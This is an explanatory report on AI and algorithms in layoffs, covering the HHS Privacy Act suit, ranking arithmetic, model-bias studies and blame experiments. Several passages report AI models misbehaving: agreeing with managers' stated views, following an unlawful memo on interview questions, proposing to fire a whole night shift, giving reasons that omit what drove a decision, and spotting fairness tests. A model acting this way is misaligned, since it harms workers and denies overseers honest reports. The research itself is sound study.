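The defence fits less well with the case of Melissa Adams, another plaintiff, who worked from home in Massachusetts for an office based in Washington. Her notice said that everyone in her unit was losing their job, yet her supervisor and the person who reported to her both stayed. The plaintiffs think the records had placed her in the department's Boston office, which HHS was closing. If so, she lost her job because HHS cut by office without an accurate record of who worked where.

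The plaintiffs rely on the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people sue a federal agency that harms them by acting on inaccurate records. They must prove that they would have kept their jobs if the records had been accurate, and that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. They also invoke 1988 amendments on "computer matching", the comparison of different agencies' databases to find, for example, people wrongly claiming benefits. Before acting against anyone on the basis of a match, an agency must independently verify the information and give the person a chance to contest it. Congress added this early requirement for human review because it worried that people would lose benefits over unverified computer output. One question in the case is whether the requirement covers what HHS did.

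In January 2026 Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let most of the lawsuit, *Jackson v. Kennedy*, go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and Howell found only that those claims, if true, would be enough. Her opinion therefore does not establish that wrong ratings cost anyone a job. The allegations about ratings were sufficient, so she didn't need to consider the errors about offices. She was unimpressed by the weekend of checking, though, and pointed out that it came before 10,000 terminations.

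The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose notice contradicted their official records. Arguments over that request were due to finish on 30 November 2026, and motions that could decide the case without a trial are due in March 2027, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jackson v. Kennedy* page. HHS has withdrawn many of the original notices, including around 400 at its workplace safety institute, according to Government Executive's *Laid off HHS employees win judge approval to seek class action suit* (2026). It was still carrying out others in May 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Health Department Workers Face Fresh Layoffs, Reclassifications* (2026) reports.

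The plaintiffs' case is about bad records and hurried checking, and it doesn't depend on AI having chosen anybody. A separate ruling in October 2026 found that OPM had unlawfully let DOGE see sensitive data on federal employees (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026). That ruling doesn't depend on AI having chosen anybody either, because having access to personnel files is different from using them, with or without a model, to pick people for dismissal.

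HHS made a simpler mistake six months after the first round. On 10 October 2025, during a government shutdown, it sent layoff notices to about 1,760 people when it had meant to send 982, so about 44 percent of the notices were wrong. *Health Department Accidentally Laid Off Nearly 800 Workers* (Kullgren, 2025) reports that the department's personnel chief, Thomas Nagy, told a court the cause was "data discrepancies and processing errors". Counting the notices before sending them would have caught the mistake, without anyone having to understand the software or review individual files.

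Within days the department withdrew the mistaken notices and a few others, leaving 954 notices, according to Nagy (2025), in *Declaration of Thomas J. Nagy Jr*. In November it reinstated those employees as well, with back pay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reinstates all workers laid off during shutdown*. The unions that sued over the shutdown layoffs have since reached a settlement in principle with the government, according to Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*.

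### Who answered for the cuts

Two leaders said publicly that the decision was theirs. Agapitov signed the Xsolla email and then took questions from anyone who joined his press conference. Kennedy told Congress that Musk had helped identify waste, "but it was up to me to make the decision". Both accepted a kind of accountability, but only for the decision to make cuts. Kennedy could hardly have known which rating his department had on file for Catherine Jackson, and his taking responsibility for 10,000 layoffs did not explain why she was among them.

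The companies in the other cases did not name an individual as responsible. Amazon's lawyer presented the supervisors' lack of input as a feature of the system. Estée Lauder attributed 99 percent of its decision to human judgment without saying whose. Bienasz (2022) reports in *Facebook Contract Workers Were Reportedly Let Go in a Zoom Call* that Accenture's representatives did not show their names on the video call. The workers therefore had nobody to go back to with questions.

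The HHS lawsuit is unlikely to fill this gap even if the plaintiffs win, because the court could find the government liable without deciding who deserves the blame. The plaintiffs originally sued Kennedy, Musk and other officials alongside the agencies. Howell removed all the individuals because suing officials in their official capacity duplicates a suit against the agency, and the plaintiffs conceded that this would not narrow the case. What the officials knew still matters, since the plaintiffs must show that the violation was intentional or willful. But any damages, which start at $1,000 a person, would come from the government.

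None of these organisations is known to have traced a mistaken cut to a named person. After the October notices, an HHS official told reporters that there had been a glitch in the system, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). Pharmaphorum's *Chaos as layoffs start to hit HHS agencies* reports that the department attributed some of the mistakes to "coding errors" in job classifications. These explanations are compatible with Nagy's and may well be accurate, but they describe the errors as things that had happened to the data. Somebody entered those codes or wrote the query that misread them, and somebody approved a mailing with 778 names too many.

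The plaintiffs in the HHS case come closest to identifying an individual, in their account of the FDA's technology office. In March 2025 an HHS employee who worked with DOGE asked the office which of its systems were "mission critical" and who supported them, and wanted an answer as soon as possible. The head of the office, Vid Desai, was on leave, so his chief of information security sent back a list without consulting him. After 1 April the people on the list, including the security chief, appeared to have kept their jobs, while Desai and others had lost theirs.

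If this account is right, one official's hurried list helped determine who stayed, and no algorithm was needed. The list still worked much like a software recommendation. The people who acted on it didn't know how he had drawn it up, and he may not have known they would use it to decide on layoffs.

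## How systems score workers for a cut, and what tests of them have found

A person can recalculate a conventional scoring program's list by hand, because each number comes from a record and a rule that someone chose. A general-purpose language model given the same personnel files follows no such rule, so researchers test it by changing one detail in a file, such as the name, and checking whether the answer changes. Nearly all published tests concern hiring rather than layoffs.

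### From records to a ranked list

For the insurer that has to cut twelve of its sixty claims handlers, the program starts with a row for each handler and a column for each thing the insurer wants to count: the manager's rating, the number of claims closed, activity logs such as hours signed in, and perhaps a prediction of how likely the handler is to resign. Unlike the other columns, the prediction comes from a second model, which a vendor has fitted to the records of past employees. That model's weights reflect who left in the past, and nobody at the insurer decided which factors should matter.

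The columns are in different units, so the program converts them to a common scale, often 0 to 100. The conversion method can change the result. Suppose every handler closes between 55 and 60 claims a month. If the program gives the lowest figure 0 and the highest 100, a handler who closes 56 gets 20 points and one who closes 59 gets 80. If it instead expresses each figure as a percentage of the highest, they get 93 and 98.

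The program then multiplies each converted figure by a weight and adds up the results. Here are two invented handlers under two sets of weights:

| | Rating | Output | Skills | Total if rating counts 50%, output 30%, skills 20% | Total if rating counts 30%, output 50%, skills 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 72 | 64 |
| Handler B | 60 | 90 | 70 | 71 | 77 |

Swapping two of the weights moves A from one point ahead to 13 points behind. An employer could defend either set of weights.

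The last step is the cutoff. If the insurer needs twelve names, the cutoff is the twelfth-lowest score, and the people on either side of it may differ by a fraction of a point. A slightly more generous manager could have raised either person's score by much more than that. If A and B were the two people at the cutoff, A would keep her job under the first set of weights and lose it under the second.

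### Four months of leave

Output usually enters the score as a monthly average, which depends on which months the program counts. Suppose a claims handler closes 80 claims in every month she works but spends four months of the year on parental leave. If the program counts those four months as zeros, it divides her 640 claims by 12 and gets an average of 53.3. She then ranks below a colleague who worked all year and closed 60 a month. Dividing by the eight months she worked gives an average of 80, a third higher than his.

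Deleting the leave records from the data wouldn't prevent this, because the zeros contain the same information. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* explains a related claim that workers suing Meta make about its productivity metrics. Using the right number of months would also correct only one column. Her hours signed in over the year would still be low, and her output might also be low in the weeks when she was handing over her cases or building up new ones.

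### The four-fifths rule

American employers often check a draft layoff list for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule fits hiring most naturally, because people want to be selected, so the equivalent rate for a layoff is the share of each group who keep their jobs.

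Suppose a company employs 40 women and 160 men and lays off 10 of each. It keeps 75 percent of the women and 93.75 percent of the men. The ratio of those rates is 0.80, so the company just meets the rule. But it has cut 25 percent of the women and 6.25 percent of the men, so women lost their jobs at four times the rate of men. If the cuts had fallen evenly, only four of the twenty people laid off would have been women.

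A test of two proportions measures whether chance could easily produce a gap that large. It divides the difference between the two cut rates by the spread to expect from chance alone:

z = (0.25 − 0.0625) ÷ √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/40 + 1/160)) ≈ 3.5

The 0.10 is the share of all staff whom the company laid off, and the 0.90 is the share it kept. Statisticians usually treat a z above about 2 as significant, so chance is a poor explanation here. The result doesn't prove discrimination, but the company needs to explain it.

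The two checks disagree because retention rates stay close to 100 percent when an employer cuts few people, so the ratio between two groups' rates stays close to 1. A company that laid off a fifth of its women and no men would still score 0.80. The z test is weak for small groups because its result depends on how many workers there are. If a team of 4 women and 16 men loses one of each, the percentages are the same as before, but z is only about 1.1.

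### When a language model makes the list

A manager who pastes a team's reviews into a chatbot and asks which three people to let go skips most of these steps. The model generates its answer piece by piece, and anything in the prompt can affect each piece, including the order of the files and the adjectives in the reviews. The model may well produce a table of scores and weights, but the table is also generated text. Unless the model writes and runs a program, nothing guarantees that the ranking follows from the numbers.

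Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that the same model's scores and decisions can be inconsistent. They gave four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and asked for verdicts in several formats. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted both versions every time.

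The cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, so a score of 60 would roughly mean "yes" from the first model and "no" from the other two. If managers in a company each choose their own assistant, the personnel department can't sensibly merge the scores into one list.

### Sex, race and age

Rozado (2026) tested a layoff decision directly in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado gave 20 language models documents about two people and told them to pick one. In some scenarios the person picked would benefit, for instance by getting a promotion. In twelve others the person picked would be worse off, and in one of these the model had to compare managers' assessments of two employees and decide which to lay off. Rozado ran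 each pair of documents twice, swapping the labels for sex or ethnicity, so that neither group had better files overall.

Across about 24,000 choices with bad outcomes, the models picked men 51.3 percent of the time and women 48.7 percent. The layoff scenario on its own showed no significant difference by sex, and ethnicity made no significant difference in any model's choices when the outcome was bad. When the outcome was good, however, the models picked women 56.4 percent of the time. The models leaned towards women for promotions but hardly towards men for layoffs, which is a reason to be careful about applying any of the hiring studies to layoffs.

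The result is reassuring but narrow. If the choices were split evenly among the scenarios, about 2,000 concerned layoffs, so the test could have missed a bias of a percentage point or two. The task was also far simpler than a real layoff, with only two people to compare, and Rozado did not vary age, disability or leave. The report came out in January 2026, so the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

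*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) also found little difference by race or sex in newer models. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Names signalled the applicants' race and sex, and the rest of the file was balanced across groups. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale, but this difference fell short of the corrected threshold.

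A model could behave well only because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models applications that were identical except for the names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, as real files do, they did so 2 percent of the time. The ranking results come from the second version, so the absence of a clear gap is more believable.

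Older models did worse. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which five models, GPT-4o and others from the same period or earlier, favoured women and marked down Black men. *BiasLab* (2026) cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured White-associated names in 85 percent of cases. The test methods changed along with the models, so the comparison doesn't establish that developers have since fixed the problem.

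However, Tech Brew reports that Princeton and Chicago researchers found newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorting ethnic groups into different kinds of job more sharply than their predecessors did. The models were generalising from a few past outcomes. An employer that shows a model workers' earlier review results could lead it to make the same mistake.

Group averages can also hide large and arbitrary differences between individuals. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect from Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. But individual scores varied with the surname. GPT-OSS-120B scored an IT résumé 85 under both Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it scored the résumé 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the gaps cancelled out. A handler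 who lost 23 points this way could easily land in the bottom twelve, and neither the four-fifths rule nor a z test would detect it.

The evidence on age is thin and mixed. For a study in *Nature* in October 2025, researchers had ChatGPT write and then rate more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average than the men. It gave older men the highest ratings. The University of Melbourne's *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, by contrast, reports bias against older applicants.

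The only test here of how AI treats leave used chatbots from 2023. In NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*, researchers added a gap for parental duties to some résumés, and some of the models misjudged the candidates as a result. Because the test was about hiring and the models are obsolete, it provides little evidence of how a current model would treat the handler with four months of leave.

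### Order, wording and style

The position of a file in the prompt can matter as much as the name on it. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, being listed first raised candidates by an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four. That was about twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be equal. In Rozado's test, models picked the first person 57.2 percent of the time when the outcome was good, but this tendency was much weaker or absent when the outcome was bad.

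Roy and colleagues found the reverse. All four models they tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. Since the direction of the order effect varies between models, an employer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, but running each comparison in both orders would at least expose it. The effect could also have legal consequences. If the personnel system exports staff in order of hiring date, the effect favors or penalizes seniority, which tends to go with age.

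Tests of wording have had mixed results. Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased their instructions in two ways, and the gap between Black and White names did not change. But *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which varied the language of job adverts, found that non-White candidates did better than White ones when the advert used inclusive language and worse when it stressed cultural fit. The results may differ because a paraphrase keeps the criteria the same, whereas "cultural fit" adds a new and vague one. A manager drafting a layoff prompt could easily write something similar, such as "keep the people who fit where we're going".

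A model may also score a file differently depending on who or what wrote it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. The models preferred their own versions to the human originals even after the researchers controlled for quality, and the major models showed a bias of 67 to 82 percent on the study's measure. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

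The models were from GPT-4o's generation. Simple countermeasures, such as telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, reduced the bias by between 17 and 63 percent. The study did not test performance reviews. If the effect carries over to them, an employee could gain or lose points depending on which chatbot her manager used to write her review.

### Reasons that don't match the decision

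An employer who reads the model's explanation may still miss these problems. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decision but were missing from its stated reasons. They created pairs of files that differed in one respect and collected the pairs where the decision flipped. A second model then checked whether the explanations cited that factor as a justification. The researchers counted a factor as an unstated bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the explanations cited it in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases.

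In the hiring task, which used 1,336 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, each of the seven models had at least one such bias. The effects were small, about 3 to 5 percentage points in the rate of interview offers, and mostly favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants with better Spanish. All seven models date from 2025.

In the study's loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debt that was too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debt. Each explanation is sensible by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one, as a manager reading a layoff recommendation would, could not tell that anything else had affected the decision.

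Explanations can also change to fit a decision that someone has improperly influenced. When Roy and colleagues tested this kind of interference, 93 decisions changed as the intruder wanted, and each time the justification had a new flaw.

### What the manager seems to want

Models often agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models went along with users' wrong opinions regardless of how much expertise the user claimed, and did so more when the opinion began "I believe" than "They believe". The tests were not about personnel decisions, but managers often state their own opinion when they ask a question, as in "I think Dana is the weakest, do you agree?", which is a bad way to get an independent opinion.

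In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four 2025 models three business problems, each containing a flawed order from a superior. Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged all three orders, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted an order that made no sense but objected to an unethical one. DeepSeek 3.2 accepted all three, and when told to invent a cause for an incident, it produced a plan that included the line "Fire the entire night shift team for the implicated period". The study used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so it is weak evidence of how these models generally behave.

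In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) ran a much larger test of whether models follow American employment law when an employer nudges them not to. They told 18 models to pick 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under federal law and guidance. One of the unlawful questions was how many days the applicant had been sick last year. When the prompt described only the job, unlawful questions averaged at most 6.6 percent of any model's selections.

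The researchers then added a memo. Requests from a hiring manager or a senior executive had some effect, but a company policy that required personal questions, or an insurer's demand for staff without existing medical conditions, had much more. Under the policy memo, the unlawful share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's selections rose from zero to 63.4 percent. Picking at random would have produced 25 percent, so this wasn't carelessness about the law. The model's selections followed the memo. (The researchers had switched off its extended reasoning to make the models comparable.)

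Personnel professionals who did the same task also had a higher unlawful share with the memo, at 11.6 percent compared with 1.2 percent without it. Nine of the 18 models did worse than that. Newer models were often much better. Under the insurer's memo, the share was 41.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6 percent for its successor, GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no measurable increase under any of the memos.

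A short instruction naming the relevant laws removed most of the problem. Averaged over the four memos, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful share from 36.9 to 1.2 percent, and under the policy memo it cut the professionals' share to 1.9 percent. Adding the text of the laws helped little more, which suggests that the models already had the legal information and needed only a prompt to apply it. In a layoff, though, the employer already has workers' sick days on file and doesn't need to ask about them, and the manager who wants them counted is often the person writing the prompt.

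## Experiments on whom people blame

Psychologists and economists have studied whom people blame for errors involving machines, but mostly in bank lending, hiring and laboratory games, and hardly at all in layoffs. Many of these studies are vignette experiments, in which people judge written scenarios that differ in one randomly assigned feature. Two results seem to contradict each other. Laboratory participants were more lenient toward someone who had handed a task to a machine, but participants in a later series of vignette experiments held a bank employee more responsible for an error when the employee's partner was an AI.

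### Handing a task to a machine

When Lufthansa's fares jumped after a rival went bankrupt in 2017, the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can use algorithms to avoid blame.

In a 2019 experiment at a German university, 149 people each solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another person in the session for 76 of them and a program for the other 73. The program made mistakes as often as the people in the room did, so nobody had a reason to think it better or worse. The computer then picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and a third participant received extra money only if the answer that counted was right.

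The third participant could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They had to set an amount in advance for success and for failure, both when the chooser did the work and when the delegate did.

After a success, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. After a failure, people in the group with human delegates gave an average of 7.29 units to a chooser who had relied on their own work and 8.26 to one who had delegated. In the group with the machine, the averages were 8.53 and 12.96, so delegating to the machine earned a chooser 4.43 more units, or about 44 cents. On average, participants rewarded even choosers who had cost them money, so the experiment measured differences in the size of a reward.

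Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. Their evidence for this contrast is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The 4.43-unit difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the 0.97-unit difference in the human group was not, but the researchers report no direct test of whether failed delegation to a machine earned more than failed delegation to a person. In a rough test using their averages and spreads, the gap between 12.96 and 8.26 is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The 4.43-unit difference was also the only significant one of four such comparisons, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment gives reason to suspect that machines deflect blame better than people do, but it doesn't establish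 this.

### Sharing a task with a machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four vignette experiments about a bank. In the scenario, a two-member team processed loan applications, and an internal investigation later found the team responsible for an error. Depending on the version, the team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. Nothing in the scenario indicated which member had made the mistake.

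Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee was wholly responsible and 50 meant an even split. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else. The effect size d in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants | Error | Who was judged | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner | d |
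|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 602 | Falsified client finances | Another employee | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 296 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 601 | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

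The employee's share of the responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one in every comparison. The paper reports one figure as both 65.6 and 64.6, and using the lower value would make the largest gap 13 points. People who imagined themselves in the job tended to assign more than half of the responsibility to a human colleague, but they did this less, or not at all, with an AI. The finding fits the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for failures outside their control.

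Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Without preregistration, researchers can more easily choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that favours their theory. The first study's result (p = 0.036) would be easy to doubt on its own, but the other three studies used much the same method and gave p-values below 0.001. It's hard to see how flexible analysis could have produced all of them.

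The explanation for this effect is less certain than the effect itself. Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human responsible because they see an AI as less free to act otherwise. In the study of 602 people, participants rated the employee as more autonomous than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee might have rated the employee as freer to act just to be consistent. The researchers also never varied how autonomous the AI was. The fourth study tested another explanation, that people excuse the AI because it seems to have less of a mind. Participants did think it had less of a mind, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

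In the falsification scenario, people disagreed much more about responsibility when an employee was paired with an AI than with another human. Answers about two human employees clustered around an even split, with a standard deviation of 11 points. With an AI in the team, people were more inclined on average to hold the employee responsible, but the standard deviation was 23 points.

### Why the two results differ

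One explanation is that someone who delegates a task isn't there when the mistake happens, while a teammate could have caught it. Research on self-driving cars supports this. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) cite earlier work in which people held the user more responsible for a crash when the car was only partly autonomous, and blamed the developer more when it was fully autonomous.

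An older experiment counts against the explanation that teamwork with a machine is enough to concentrate responsibility on the human. Feier and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which players divided money, sharing the decision with either a person or a machine. Players' sense of their own responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two cases. However, the study may have been too small to detect a difference, or the players may have seen nothing to feel guilty about.

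The two sets of experiments also differ in ways unrelated to delegation. The puzzle participants had lost money themselves and paid real rewards, while the bank participants judged an imaginary wrong that had not harmed them. Perhaps most important, the slider measures a share of responsibility, while the payments measure an amount.

A person's share of the blame can rise while the amount they receive falls. Suppose observers assign 100 units of blame when two employees falsify a client's finances, but only 60 when an employee and an AI do it. An employee with a 51 percent share in the human team gets 51 units, while an employee with a 65 percent share who is paired with the AI gets 39. At these shares, the total has to fall by a little more than a fifth before the employee paired with the AI receives less blame. Such a fall is plausible, since Feier and colleagues cite research by Bigman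 and others in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than at discrimination by a person. Nyilasy and colleagues did not measure total blame, so their results can't rule out that the employee paired with the AI receives less of it.

The difference between delegating and teamwork is therefore a reasonable explanation, but it has not been tested. A test would need to vary both the arrangement and the partner, keep the error the same, and have people rate each party on a separate scale.

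Whether the explanation is right matters because employers can often describe the same layoff process in either way. An executive who approves a list of twelve names might say that the software selected them, or that she made the decision with the software's help. Amazon's accounts of its Baltimore firings differed in much this way, depending on the audience. If the explanation is right, the executive would get less blame under the first description than under the second, even though she did the same thing.

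### Blame for the developer and the employer

The slider let participants assign responsibility to only two parties, so they could not blame the bank or the company that built the AI. Lima and colleagues let people blame several parties independently. In their first study, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a junior software developer whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job. The rejection email gave no reason, said she lacked experience, or said the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the employer each deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

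| Reason in the email | AI system | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Lack of experience | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| Applicant is a woman | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |

Participants placed substantial blame on the employer in every version, although the AI had made the decision. Compared with giving no reason, open discrimination raised blame for the developer by about 1.7 points and for the employer by about 1.2, but did not significantly change blame for the AI. Participants apparently saw the sexist rule as something people had put into the AI or failed to remove.

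In these results, explaining a decision did not change how much people blamed the employer unless the explanation was itself objectionable, although some scholars have proposed explainable AI as a way to keep humans answerable for a system's decisions. A company worried only about its reputation would gain little by giving laid-off workers the software's reasons, and could lose a good deal if the reasons looked bad.

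In three studies with 1,153 people in total, Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written comments on how much they blamed the AI. Participants who treated the AI as a proper target of blame gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did. They blamed the employer or other user about as much as everyone else did, and the developer slightly more. This is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign people's opinions about machines. Still, it suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to distribute, contrary to the assumption behind the slider in the bank studies.

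The other two studies were set in a hospital, where an AI wrongly judged that an emergency patient was not in critical condition. In some versions the patient received medication after eight hours, and in others the patient died waiting. In both studies, the death raised average blame for the hospital from about 4.4 to 5.2. Participants in the hiring study had rated Taylor's rejection as only moderately harmful, at 3.86 out of 6. Most people would probably consider losing a job worse than not getting one, so employers might expect more blame for a bad layoff than the hiring figures suggest.

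The hiring study can't show whether using an AI protected the employer from blame, because no version of it had a human reject Taylor. It also treated the employer as a single party. In a real layoff, people might blame the chief executive, the head of personnel and the line manager to very different degrees.

### Whether people hand over dismissals to avoid blame

If people expect a machine to reduce the blame they receive, they should be more willing to use one for unpleasant decisions. In *Blame the Machine*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested this with 288 graduate students and young professionals, nearly all German. Participants imagined that they were the chief information officer of a large company and predicted how ten of its software engineers would perform as consultants. Some were told that the company would dismiss the lowest scorers, and others that it would promote the highest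 scorers. Before starting, each participant could choose to have an algorithm make the predictions instead.

In the dismissal version, 25 percent of participants delegated to the algorithm, compared with 21 percent in the promotion version, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.37). Seeing the algorithm at work mattered more. Of the participants who had watched it make errors in ten practice rounds, 15 percent delegated, compared with 30 percent of those who hadn't, even though the algorithm was about as accurate as the participants were.

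Similarly, participants in the puzzle experiment were not significantly more likely to delegate to the machine than to a person, even though delegating to the machine brought them better rewards when things went wrong.

Neither experiment is a strong test of blame avoidance, though. In the dismissal study, nobody could blame anybody, and a participant's chance of winning a gift voucher depended on the predictions. A manager who has to face the people she dismisses has a much stronger motive to be able to say that the computer chose them.

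### How fair workers find an algorithm's choice

Workers can think a process is unfair without blaming anyone in particular. More researchers have studied fairness than blame, and the fairness studies have examined situations closer to layoffs.

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, told 199 American adults about a company that was laying off or promoting half its workforce. Either its division managers or an algorithm chose the people, in both cases based on "a variety of factors". Participants rated the managers' choice as fairer, with an average of 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for the algorithm's (d = 0.50). They rated layoffs as less fair than promotions, but the gap between managers and algorithm did not differ significantly for layoffs and promotions.

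Participants guessed that the algorithm weighed more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6, but they thought it ignored the ones that are hard to count, such as leadership and attitude towards clients. The more they thought so, the less fair they found the decision. A later, preregistered study of performance reviews, with 197 students, found a similar gap (d = 0.39) even after the researchers had listed exactly what the manager or algorithm would consider.

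Newman and colleagues also surveyed 1,654 employees of a large private university about a new way of deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. The staff knew that their personnel department was planning changes but not what the changes were, so the proposal may have felt more real than most scenarios. The algorithm's disadvantage shrank to 0.17 points (d = 0.11). The kind of information used made more difference. Employees preferred a process based on leadership and attitudes to one based on hours and completed projects by 0.28 points, whether a person or an algorithm ran it. This suggests that if a manager at the insurer cutting twelve claims handlers ranked people strictly by cases closed, it would seem nearly as unfair as a program doing the same.

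Another of their studies bears on human review. It described four ways of setting bonuses to 189 people:

- an algorithm alone;
- an algorithm whose figures the personnel team could move by up to 10 percent;
- the personnel team with the option of consulting an algorithm;
- the personnel team alone.

Participants found the two processes led by people fairer than the two led by the algorithm (d = 0.47). Newman and colleagues infer that letting people make small adjustments to the result does not make an algorithm seem fair. This inference goes slightly beyond the reported tests, which combine the four processes in various ways and never compare the algorithm alone with the adjustable one. Still, the study does not support an employer's expectation that workers will accept an algorithm's list because a manager can change a name or two.

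Later experiments have found that people sometimes prefer decisions from a machine, particularly when the news is bad. Chao and Choi (2026) report that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily from an AI than from a human manager, because they see the AI as less emotional and so more impartial. HKUST Business Review's *Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI* describes six experiments with more than 2,500 business students and working adults. Participants imagined, for example, that a colleague had taken credit for their work and that a bonus or promotion depended on how the company settled the dispute.

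*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) describes a laboratory study by Corgnet (2023) in which workers actually lost their places, with similar results. Either a person or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive one, while human bosses could choose as they liked. Dismissed workers tended to react more negatively to the human bosses. Workers who stayed generally performed better when a human had kept them on, but the difference was not significant for most tasks.

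This is the closest thing to an experiment on layoffs by algorithm, but its two conditions differ in more than who made the choice, because the algorithm followed a fixed rule and the bosses didn't have to. Workers may have resented the bosses' discretion rather than the fact that a human chose. If so, a manager who had to follow a seniority list would cause no more anger than a program would.

The same distinction may explain why these results differ from Newman and colleagues'. In a dispute between colleagues, or a contest with a clear measure of output, the obvious danger is that the boss has a favourite, and an algorithm seems to protect against that. When a company judges years of someone's work, the danger is that the judge will miss something important, which an algorithm seems more likely to do. Real layoffs involve both dangers. A worker whose manager dislikes her may well prefer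 the algorithm, while a colleague who spends his days calming difficult clients would want somebody to know about that work.

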